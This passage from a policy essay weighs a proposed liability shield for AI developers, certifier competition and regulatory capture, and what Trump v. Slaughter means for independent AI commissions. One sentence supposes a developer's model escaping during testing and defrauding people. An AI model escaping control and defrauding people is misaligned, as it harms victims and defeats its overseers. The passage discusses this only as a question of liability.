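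One argument for the liability shield is that AI resembles other basic technologies, such as the telephone, and victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds and sells spring water that gives human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything others then do with it. Another argument is that lawsuits are expensive, with only about half of the money reaching victims, and would let judges and juries with no expertise set the first safety standards.

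The comparison is limited because a telephone company cannot recognise a fraud as it happens without listening to calls, whereas developers already monitor how people use their models and refuse some requests. Ball accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its own model escaped during testing and defrauded people, so the shield would not cover most of the incidents of 2026.

Competition among regulators has a poor record where companies choose their own regulator. The 2004 exemption from state lending laws made a national bank charter more attractive, and factories in Gujarat that chose their auditors got lenient ones. Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, with government overseeing the private bodies. But the government would then have to tell good certifiers from lax ones, as FAA officials had to do with Boeing's unit, and that requires much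 of the expertise Ball doubts an agency would have.

The shield could also outlast the oversight that justified it. Companies that had built their business on immunity would defend it, as online services have defended Section 230. An expiry date, or a rule that the shield lapses if the government withdraws a certifier's authorisation, would reduce that risk.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and independent commissions

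An AI regulator could instead be a commission like the NRC, whose members serve fixed terms and come from both parties. Congress has usually let presidents dismiss such commissioners only for causes like neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without claiming any such cause. Lower courts ruled that she could return to work. On 22 September 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the dismissal stand while it considered the case. It also agreed to decide whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, which allows Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal without cause. It heard argument on 8 December 2025, when most of the conservative justices seemed to favour the president.

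If the final judgment favors Slaughter, Congress could still create an AI commission whose members a president cannot dismiss at will. If it favors Trump, Congress could not pass a law giving that protection to any commission with powers like the FTC's, because the ruling would rest on the Constitution. The justices have suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case, but it would be hard to argue that an AI regulator has the same history.

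Presidential control has already had practical effects. A February 2025 order required independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner.

Supporters of presidential control argue that voters can punish a president for a bad regulator but have no way to punish a commissioner. The history of regulatory capture partly supports this argument. The Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, two of the most cited examples of capture, were both independent commissions. Their members had fixed terms, which protected them from presidents but did not shield them from the influence of railroads and airlines.

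A developer can influence a commission more quickly if it answers to the president, because a friendly president can replace its members. The developer can also lose that influence more easily at the next election. Commissioners protected from removal take longer to win over, but any whom the industry did win over could stay in office under a president who wanted stricter rules. State regulators are unaffected because their independence depends on state law, so New York's legislature will decide whom the state's new AI office answers to.
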